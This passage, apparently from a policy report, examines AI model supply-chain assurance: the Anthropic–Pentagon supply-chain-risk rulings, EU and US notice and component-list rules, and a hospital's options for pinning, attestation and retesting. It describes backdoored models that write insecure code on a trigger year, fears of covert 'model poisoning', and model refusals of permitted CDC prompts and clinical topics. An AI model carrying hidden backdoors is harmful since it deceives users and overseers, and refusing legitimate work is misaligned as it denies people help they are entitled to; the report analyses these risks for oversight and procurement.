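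Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a similar design in June 2025, in which a server releases keys only to machines with the expected measurement. They described it as an early sketch. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to specific weights. FlashProve can tie outputs to weights for Llama 4 Maverick, but Anthropic has not published a version for Claude.

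According to noze, the best evidence a company can show an auditor today for most hosted models is a log. Logging is off by default on Amazon Bedrock.

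## What do laws and public purchasing rules require about model changes and upstream parts?

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Its stated worry was that Anthropic, which trains Claude, could change the model in ways that would harm the military. Nobody had hacked the company or tampered with its products. Two federal courts have since reviewed the label under different laws and reached opposite results.

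### How the dispute began

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

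In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance, arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the first and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

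Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal. He relied on Section 3252, a law that covers sensitive national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which defines risk more broadly. An early analysis in Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of these powers before then, in September 2025.

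The justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Part of his evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record connect this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

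### What Anthropic could actually change

Anthropic told the California court that once a Claude model runs on a Pentagon system, the company can't access it, alter it or shut it down, and the model doesn't change by itself. Anthropic also said it can't patch a model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new one and supply it as a complete replacement. The government did not rebut this account.

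The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before they approve it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behaviour with baseline results and with people's answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. The Pentagon therefore has much more control over model changes than customers of ordinary hosted models do.

The government's case changed during the litigation. On 17 March, Michael told the court it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or switch it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. In later filings, government lawyers described the threat as "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly build its own moral and policy judgements into a future version. They said access to a model already in use was not the Pentagon's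 "true concern".

### The two rulings

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the Section 3252 designation of Anthropic. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, add harmful functions to it or otherwise undermine it. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Lin wrote that many suppliers could try to hide an unwanted function in an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

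She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond before they acted. She also found no evidence in the record that they had considered milder measures, which the law requires them to do. Their behaviour made her doubt that the fear was sincere. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

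The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation on 25 September by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, the ruling depended heavily on these two verbs. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. Neither meaning requires a bad motive. The judges did not question Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

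Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this view, even a customer with a stable copy depends on the supplier for the next version. The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow and uncertain inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

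Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage", she read "manipulate" as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude a contractor openly enforcing restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, and the government had argued that the two designations were separate actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive, while the D.C. Circuit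 majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company had refused a contract term.

### The arguments on each side, and the case today

A commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work, and a supplier that reserves a say over lawful uses makes this less certain, so the Pentagon's position doesn't depend on anyone expecting sabotage. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC* that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal. Lawfare considered the designation legally flawed but agreed that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised some real concerns about reliability.

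The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, had already faced a mild version of this problem in 2025. It was using the commercial Claude instead of a government version, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. Nothing in the record suggests that the agency saw the refusals as malicious, but they show that the version an organisation runs can affect which prompts the model will answer.

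Anthropic argues that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with an unsuitable product. Its lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government replied that these rules would not deal with Claude inside products that other contractors supply. Lin pointed out that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem, and that existing rules already restrict some subcontractors.

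On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the FASCSA designation remains in force.

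### Would verified, fixed versions have answered the Pentagon?

The Pentagon could have almost completely addressed the original fear of interference during an operation by recording the hash of every Claude model it tested and having its systems refuse to load any other weights. A copy already running on a Pentagon system would have kept working even if Anthropic objected to the mission. The Pentagon would also have needed to keep the software around the model unchanged. According to the undisputed evidence, Anthropic had no means of interfering anyway, so the Pentagon would mainly have used the hash to confirm this for itself.

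The fear of a poisoned update is harder to address. A valid signature and hash would show that a new model came from Anthropic and that nobody had altered it on the way, but this would do little to reassure a customer who distrusts Anthropic. Fixed versions would still have let the Pentagon decide when to update. It could have kept the old model in service while it tested the new one for as long as it liked, and gone back to the old one if it found a problem.

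Lin criticised the Pentagon for not explaining why its own tests would fail to find hidden biases. The Pentagon could have cited the backdoored models built by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, which wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave a certain year. A tester who never tried that year would have seen nothing unusual. But any AI company could hide a backdoor this way, so the research supports stricter checks on every supplier. It doesn't show that Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to hide one.

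The Pentagon and its supplier both knew which model the Pentagon was running and what the contract prohibited, so a hash or attestation could not have settled their disagreement over permitted uses. They could have resolved it only by agreeing on terms or deciding to stop working together. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, a supplier can create a supply-chain risk by openly enforcing contractual limits on use.

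A buyer can use one version of a model for several months while it examines the next, though the majority's remark about amber is a fair objection to freezing a model permanently. The Pentagon's removal order let its offices keep using the existing Claude model for up to 180 days, even after the Pentagon had called the supplier a risk.

### Rules that ask for notice

The power to exclude a supplier does not establish how other suppliers must announce a change or prove what they are running, but several other sets of rules cover parts of this.

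| Rules | Who must follow them | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| US budget office memorandum M-25-22 | Federal agencies buying AI | Issued in April 2025 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Companies that provide the models | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Mainly companies that provide the systems | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Main duties from December 2027 |
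| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Since January 2025 |
| US rules on preapproved changes to medical devices | Device makers that choose to use them | In law since December 2022 |

M-25-22, a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, encourages agencies to seek contract terms that require a vendor to give notice before adding new AI features or components. The memorandum applies to agencies, so a vendor has this duty only if the contract includes it. It also excludes AI in national security systems, so it would not have governed the Pentagon's most sensitive uses of Claude.

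The EU AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A provider must assess whether its system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a rented model can therefore comply only if it knows when the model changes. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment in July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

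Companies that provide general-purpose models already have to keep technical documentation up to date and make information available to businesses that build on their models. The Act does not give those businesses a fixed period of notice before a model changes.

DORA, the EU's law on technology risk in finance, covers contracts for services that support a critical or important function. These contracts must require the supplier to report any development that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. Suppose a bank uses a rented model to review loan applications, and the contract promises 99.9% availability and answers within two seconds. The provider could replace the model with a weaker one and still meet both targets. Whether it would have to tell the bank depends on whether the contract also specifies accuracy or a model version.

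### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed approach to model changes. A company that makes an AI medical device can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, the company lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan normally needs a new review.

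For example, the maker of software that looks for lung nodules on CT scans might plan to retrain the model on images from new types of scanner. The plan could require each new version to find at least as many nodules as the old one on a fixed set of test scans, without raising more false alarms. A version that failed would not reach hospitals. The regulator would have approved the test before anyone knew the result, so the company couldn't choose an easier one later.

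This arrangement requires more than notice, because the device's maker needs evidence about how a new version behaves before releasing it. It also depends on the maker controlling when the model changes. If the software sent scans to a rented model and the provider changed that model, the maker could test the new version first only if its contract allowed it.

### Rules that ask for a list of parts

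The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials in a common machine-readable format, covering at least a product's top-level dependencies. A list of only those dependencies would leave out the packages they install in turn. Manufacturers will have to show the list to regulators on request, but they may keep it from customers. They will also have to take care that third-party components do not compromise the product's security.

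US law requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a software bill of materials covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. Legislators wrote these requirements with conventional software in mind and did not specifically require an entry that identifies a model's weights by their hash.

The AI Act comes closer to requiring a description of the model itself. Providers of general-purpose models must tell the businesses that build on them about the model's architecture, number of parameters, release date and how it interacts with other software. For high-risk systems, the provider and its component suppliers will have to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Act exempts most free and open-source components from the written agreement requirement, but not general-purpose models.

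DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, including the subcontractors behind critical services. A regulator could use the register to find out how many banks depend on the same cloud company, but it would be much less helpful for finding out which version of a model a bank used on a given day.

US agencies mostly ask for descriptive documents. In December 2025 the budget office told them to obtain a model card or a similar document, along with the acceptable use policy, when they buy a language model. A model card describes what a developer built and how it performed in tests. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing contracts for the whole government, published a stricter draft clause in March 2026. The draft would have made contractors disclose the AI systems they use for government work and take responsibility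 for the companies that supply them. It would also have given the government the right to use the AI for any lawful purpose, the kind of term that Anthropic had refused.

None of these records shows that a hosted service is running the model the paperwork describes.

### Who checks?

For critical services, DORA requires a financial firm's contract to let the firm, or someone it appoints, inspect and audit the supplier. An auditor with that access could compare the hash of the weights on a provider's servers with the hash of the model the firm tested. DORA doesn't require this comparison, and one audit would not show what the servers were running months later.

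Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems will check their own compliance. Outside bodies will assess some biometric systems and products, such as medical devices, that already need independent assessment under other EU laws. These assessments cover a system's design, records and performance, but they don't give customers continuing proof of which model answered their requests.

Technical checks appear mainly in rules about software that customers install. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends that medical devices verify software updates cryptographically, so that they can reject altered ones. The Cyber Resilience Act will require products to protect their programs and settings against unauthorised changes, but it leaves the choice of method to manufacturers and technical standards. Both rules would help against tampering with an update between the supplier and the customer,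 but they would not have stopped October's infected LiteLLM release, which the project's own system built and signed. No rule in the table requires a provider to use remote attestation or cryptographic proofs to show which model produced a reply.

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that this is the first such state law and that the audits begin in 2028. These auditors would be well placed to check whether customers receive the same model that the company evaluated for safety, but requiring an audit does not by itself require that check. The law is also aimed at developers, so an audit of OpenAI would not detect a reseller that sold a small open model as GPT-4o-mini.

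The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. Those standards could require a company to keep a record linking each model name to the exact weights behind it, and have the auditor check that record against the servers. The commitments reported so far don't include such a check.

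## What can a buyer ask for, and how could it be checked?

A contract can require more than any of these laws does. Suppose a hospital buys an agent that reads patients' records and drafts orders for drugs and tests, which a doctor signs or rejects. A software company (the vendor) built the agent on a model that it rents from a provider through a cloud platform. The hospital's only contract is with the vendor, so anything it wants from the provider also has to be in the vendor's contract.

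*Model supply-chain tampering*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends contract terms on liability and supply-chain integrity. It also warns that customers will find it hard to detect tampering inside a provider's systems, so the hospital should ask for evidence along with each promise.

| Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy it | Who can supply it today | Remaining risk |
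|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | A hash of the weights, checked whenever the model loads | The hospital, if it runs the model; an attested service; other providers can only promise it | Filters and serving software can still change |
| Notice before change | Dated notices that match changes in the hospital's own regular tests | Most providers, for retirements | Urgent changes, and small ones nobody announces |
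| Component list | Versions and hashes that match the installed files | The vendor, for software it delivers | Hosted parts appear only as names |
| Freedom to retest | Written permission, and access to the old and new versions together | Most providers, while both are on sale | Test cases miss rare failures |
| Attested serving | A hardware-signed report, checked before the agent sends a record | Specialist hosts, for the models they run | Physical attacks; backdoors in genuine weights |
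| Incident notice | A deadline in the contract, and a list of affected dates and versions | The vendor, if its own suppliers agree | Nobody can report an attack they haven't noticed |
| Tested fallback | Results of a drill with the main model switched off | The hospital and vendor together | The fallback can change or disappear too |

The hospital can test two of these before it signs. It can name one version of a software package and time how long the vendor takes to say whether the agent contains it. In October's LiteLLM attack, the attacker was testing stolen credentials within hours, so an answer that took a week would have been little use. The hospital can also switch off the main model during a trial and watch what the agent does. An agent that stops and tells staff to write orders by hand may be safer than one that carries on with an untested model.

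The hospital should keep its own copy of its test cases. OpenAI set 30 November as the shutdown date for its evaluation platform, so customers who ran their tests there have to run them elsewhere.

### What providers promise

Microsoft promises that the weights of a generally available model on its Foundry platform will not change, and that security patches to the software running it will not affect the answers. Customers can't verify either promise directly. Providers' promises about retirement are easier to check because they include dates. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, documentation from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched on Amazon Bedrock since 7 September.

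| Provider | Notice before a production model retires | What then happens to requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months, or three for specialised variants | They fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | They fail |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days | They go to a newer model, unless the customer has switched this off or reserved capacity |
| AWS | Six months or 45 days, depending on the model | They fail |
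| Google, Gemini API | From none to about four weeks in recent cases | They often go to a newer model |

Google's practice would be the hardest for the hospital to manage. On 8 October, Google announced that it was sending all Gemini API requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older model had been in general release for eight weeks, and its introductory price was supposed to last until the end of December. An agent set to use Gemini 3.7 Flash could have kept running, with no error message, on a model the hospital had never tested.

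In September, Google described its Gemini 2.5 models as "not deprecated". It deprecated two of them on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's announcements. Since 1 December, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also gave two weeks' notice that from 15 December it will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, to Gemini 4 Carbon. Google warned that Carbon can use more tokens on complex tasks, which makes answers slower and more expensive.

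A provider may also give less notice than its policy promises. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, three months later. Its policy promises at least six months' notice except for safety or compliance reasons, and its list of retirements doesn't mention any such reason for these models. One customer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

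### The platform matters as well as the model

Cloud companies also resell other developers' models, and the terms depend on who runs the service. Anthropic notes that AWS sets its own retirement dates for models on Amazon Bedrock, as Google does for the version of Claude it manages. AWS tells Bedrock customers to rely only on the dates it publishes, except for GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's policy.

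Even Google's own models can have different terms on its two platforms. On 16 November, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a supported model, more than five weeks after the Gemini API began replacing it. The hospital's contract should therefore name the platform as well as the model. It should also require the vendor to pass on retirement notices. Anthropic emails customers who use its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the retirement dates themselves. The hospital is neither kind of customer, so it wouldn't get an email.

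Healthcare products can add more parts to track. In November, OpenAI released healthcare configurations of four models, with extra software for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources for web searches. These configurations could suit the hospital, but the software and the index can change, and the model's name doesn't identify the version of either.

### When a patient's record triggers a switch

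Medical work often involves topics that can trigger safety filters. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists toxicology, virology and drug design among the topics that can send a request from a Fable model to a less capable Opus model. The filters check everything the model reads, including files, so a toxicology report in an overdose patient's record could trigger a switch even if the doctor asked only for a routine blood test.

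The switch is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but a vendor that uses the API has to set it up. Without that setup, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a request that Fable 5 declines returns a normal response marked as a refusal, not an error. An agent that looks only for errors might record the task as finished even though it drafted no order.

The filters also change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks as a result. The model's name stayed the same, but a hospital that tested its agent in July would have seen Opus give more of the answers than it would after the update.

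Other providers have similar safeguards. OpenAI warns that extra checks on some biology requests can take time, and lets users retry with a faster model that may be less capable. The hospital should ask for the name of the model that answered each request and show it beside the draft order, so the doctor knows when to check the order more carefully.

### Three ways to buy the agent

The hospital could use an ordinary hosted model, use a hosted model with attestation, or download open weights and run them itself. To compare the costs roughly, suppose each draft order takes 100,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output across all the agent's steps. At OpenAI's launch prices for GPT-6.1 Sol ($2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens), each draft costs 25 cents. At 1,000 drafts a day, the hospital would spend about $91,000 a year.

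To run a large open model itself, the hospital might need two servers with eight GPUs each, so that the model would stay available if one server failed. At an assumed $3 per GPU per hour, the servers would cost about $420,000 a year, excluding staff. Self-hosting would become cheaper only above about 4,600 drafts a day, if two servers could handle that many. A smaller model would need less hardware.

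| | Ordinary hosted model | Hosted model with attestation | Open weights run by the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Includes the strongest closed models | Mostly open models | Open models that fit its hardware |
| Yearly cost in this example | About $91,000 | Depends on the host and model | About $420,000, plus engineers |
| Staff needed | People to run the tests | The same, plus someone to approve new server software | The same, plus engineers on call |
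| Substitution by the provider | Hard to detect | Detectable if the hardware is secure | Removed |
| Upstream compromise | Possible | Possible | Possible, and the hospital has to fix it |
| Forced retirement | Yes | Yes, if the host drops the model | No |

A well-designed attested service can also prevent the host's staff from reading a hospital's patient records. The hospital would have to weigh this benefit against the capability of the models on offer and check that the attestation covers more than a gateway.

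If the hospital hosts the model itself, no provider can substitute or retire it, but the hospital still depends on the people who trained the weights and wrote the software that runs them. The weights could contain a backdoor, and the software could contain malware. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that ready-built programs for AI chips may contain compromised code, and FINOS lists GPU firmware and operating systems among the parts that attackers can tamper with. A hosted service needs these parts too, but its provider can employ specialists to watch for problems. A hospital that couldn't install an urgent security fix on a weekend would probably be safer with a hosted model.

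### The case against strict pinning

Freezing every part of the agent after it passes its tests would protect the hospital from unexpected changes, but it would also prevent repairs. If the agent used GPT-6 Sol to read photographs of handwritten prescriptions, a completely frozen service would have kept the image fault that OpenAI fixed in September. Freezing the software packages would be riskier still, because if someone found a flaw that let outsiders read patients' records, the records would stay exposed until the hospital updated the package.

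Providers also need to respond to misuse. If someone finds a way past a model's filters to get help making a biological weapon, the provider can block it by changing the filters for everyone. If customers could keep the old filters, an attacker would need access to only one account that still had them. For similar reasons, Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model at short notice if it has security or compliance problems.

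Pinned models also don't last. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models about a year after release. Microsoft's customers can switch off automatic upgrades, but their agents then stop working when the model is retired.

The hospital could pin the weights, prompts, tool descriptions and packages, and change them only after testing. It could still let the provider change safety filters immediately, if the provider reports each change within a day and gives the new filters a version number. None of the retirement policies in the table includes these terms.

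### Updating in stages

When a new model arrives, the hospital can first run its test cases on both the old and new versions. The new version can then draft orders from real records while the old one stays in use, but nobody acts on the new drafts. If those drafts look good, one ward can start using the new version, followed by the rest of the hospital. The old version should stay available throughout the rollout in case the hospital needs to go back to it.

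If the first three stages take two weeks each, they take six weeks in total. On 23 November, Anthropic gave 60 days' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January. That would leave the hospital 18 days in January to fix any problems and move the other wards, and the trial on one ward would fall over Christmas. Two weeks' notice, as with Gemini 4 Argon, would be enough only for the first stage.

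The tests need to check the agent's output and tool calls as well as whether it still runs. A summary of Microsoft's advice on replacing models (news.baeke.info, 2026) warns that a new model can leave out data fields, call tools in a different order or write longer, more cautious summaries without causing any errors. In a hospital, a missing field could be the unit of a dose.

An urgent security fix can't wait six weeks. The hospital could run its automatic tests within a day, install the fix and have doctors check the agent's drafts more closely for the next week.

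### What retesting costs

Suppose the hospital has 500 test cases and runs each one five times to allow for random variation. At 25 cents a run, the 2,500 runs cost $625. If two clinicians each spend six minutes reviewing one draft per case, the review takes 100 hours in total and costs $15,000 at $150 an hour. Software can compare the other four drafts for each case with the reviewed one.

After a smaller change, such as new filters, the clinicians could review only the cases in which the agent's draft had changed. Reviewing 50 such cases would take them 10 hours, and the whole retest would cost about $2,100. Retesting after one new model and six smaller changes would cost the hospital about $28,000 a year, nearly a third of its bill for the model. That total excludes the work of rewriting prompts that don't suit the new model.

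Even a perfect result on 500 cases leaves room for rare mistakes. If the agent makes a dangerous error in a share p of cases, the chance that it makes none in 500 is

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰

This is 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the test can't confidently rule out an error rate just below that. At 1,000 drafts a day, a 0.6% error rate would mean six dangerous drafts daily. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 cases and $90,000 of clinicians' time.

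The second stage of the update is a cheaper way to look for rare errors. In two weeks, the new model would draft about 14,000 orders for $3,500, and software could compare them with the orders that doctors signed. Clinicians would need to review only the important differences. The comparison would still miss mistakes that the doctors had also made.

### Who pays when a swap causes harm

Suppose the provider replaces the model without telling anyone, and the new one drafts an order for ten times the correct dose. A busy doctor signs it, and the patient is badly hurt. Who ultimately pays depends on local law and the contracts. The patient would probably claim against the hospital or the doctor. The hospital could try to recover the money from the vendor, and the vendor from the provider. Both suppliers would point out that a doctor had approved the order.

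Software contracts often limit a supplier's liability, for example to one year's fees. If the patient won $2 million and the provider's liability to the vendor was capped at the $91,000 it had received, the vendor could recover less than 5% of the loss from the provider. The vendor, the hospital and their insurers would cover the rest.

The hospital would also have to prove who was responsible, and the Coalition for Secure AI notes that this becomes harder to determine when many companies contribute to an AI system. The hospital would have to show which model wrote the order, and probably that the original model would not have made the same mistake. It could run the patient's record through the original model 100 times, and 99 correct doses would be strong evidence that the original would have got the order right. But the hospital couldn't run this test if the original model had been retired.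 Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its past models, but this doesn't give customers access to them.

A contract could set a higher liability limit for undisclosed substitution and require the supplier to keep records of which model version answered each request. If the supplier couldn't produce those records after an accident, that could count as a breach. The contract could also give an independent expert access to the original model during a dispute.

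### Why one hospital has little leverage

A large provider has little reason to negotiate such terms for $91,000 a year. It also runs the same model for many customers on shared machines, so keeping an old version for one hospital would tie up expensive hardware. Microsoft tells customers who want more time that "Retirement dates aren't extendable." OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a model shuts down, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and a model's developer. A large hospital chain is more likely than a single hospital to be able to afford either option.

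Even for patient data, AI providers prefer standard terms. US hospitals need a privacy agreement with companies that handle patients' records on their behalf. Since October, administrators at eligible organisations have been able to accept OpenAI's standard agreement on a settings page. This is quick, but it doesn't let the hospital add a clause about model versions.

The hospital has more influence over the vendor than over the model provider, because the vendor is smaller and needs hospitals as customers. A vendor that serves 200 similar hospitals would spend about $18 million a year on the model and could ask the provider for better terms. Hospitals could also agree on one set of requirements and refuse to buy from vendors that don't meet them.

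A tested fallback from a different provider would also help, because the hospital or vendor could then credibly threaten to leave. Fully testing a second model once a year would cost about $15,600. The hospital would also have to keep using that model between tests. On Bedrock, AWS may cut off existing customers from a model due to retire if they haven't used it for 15 days.
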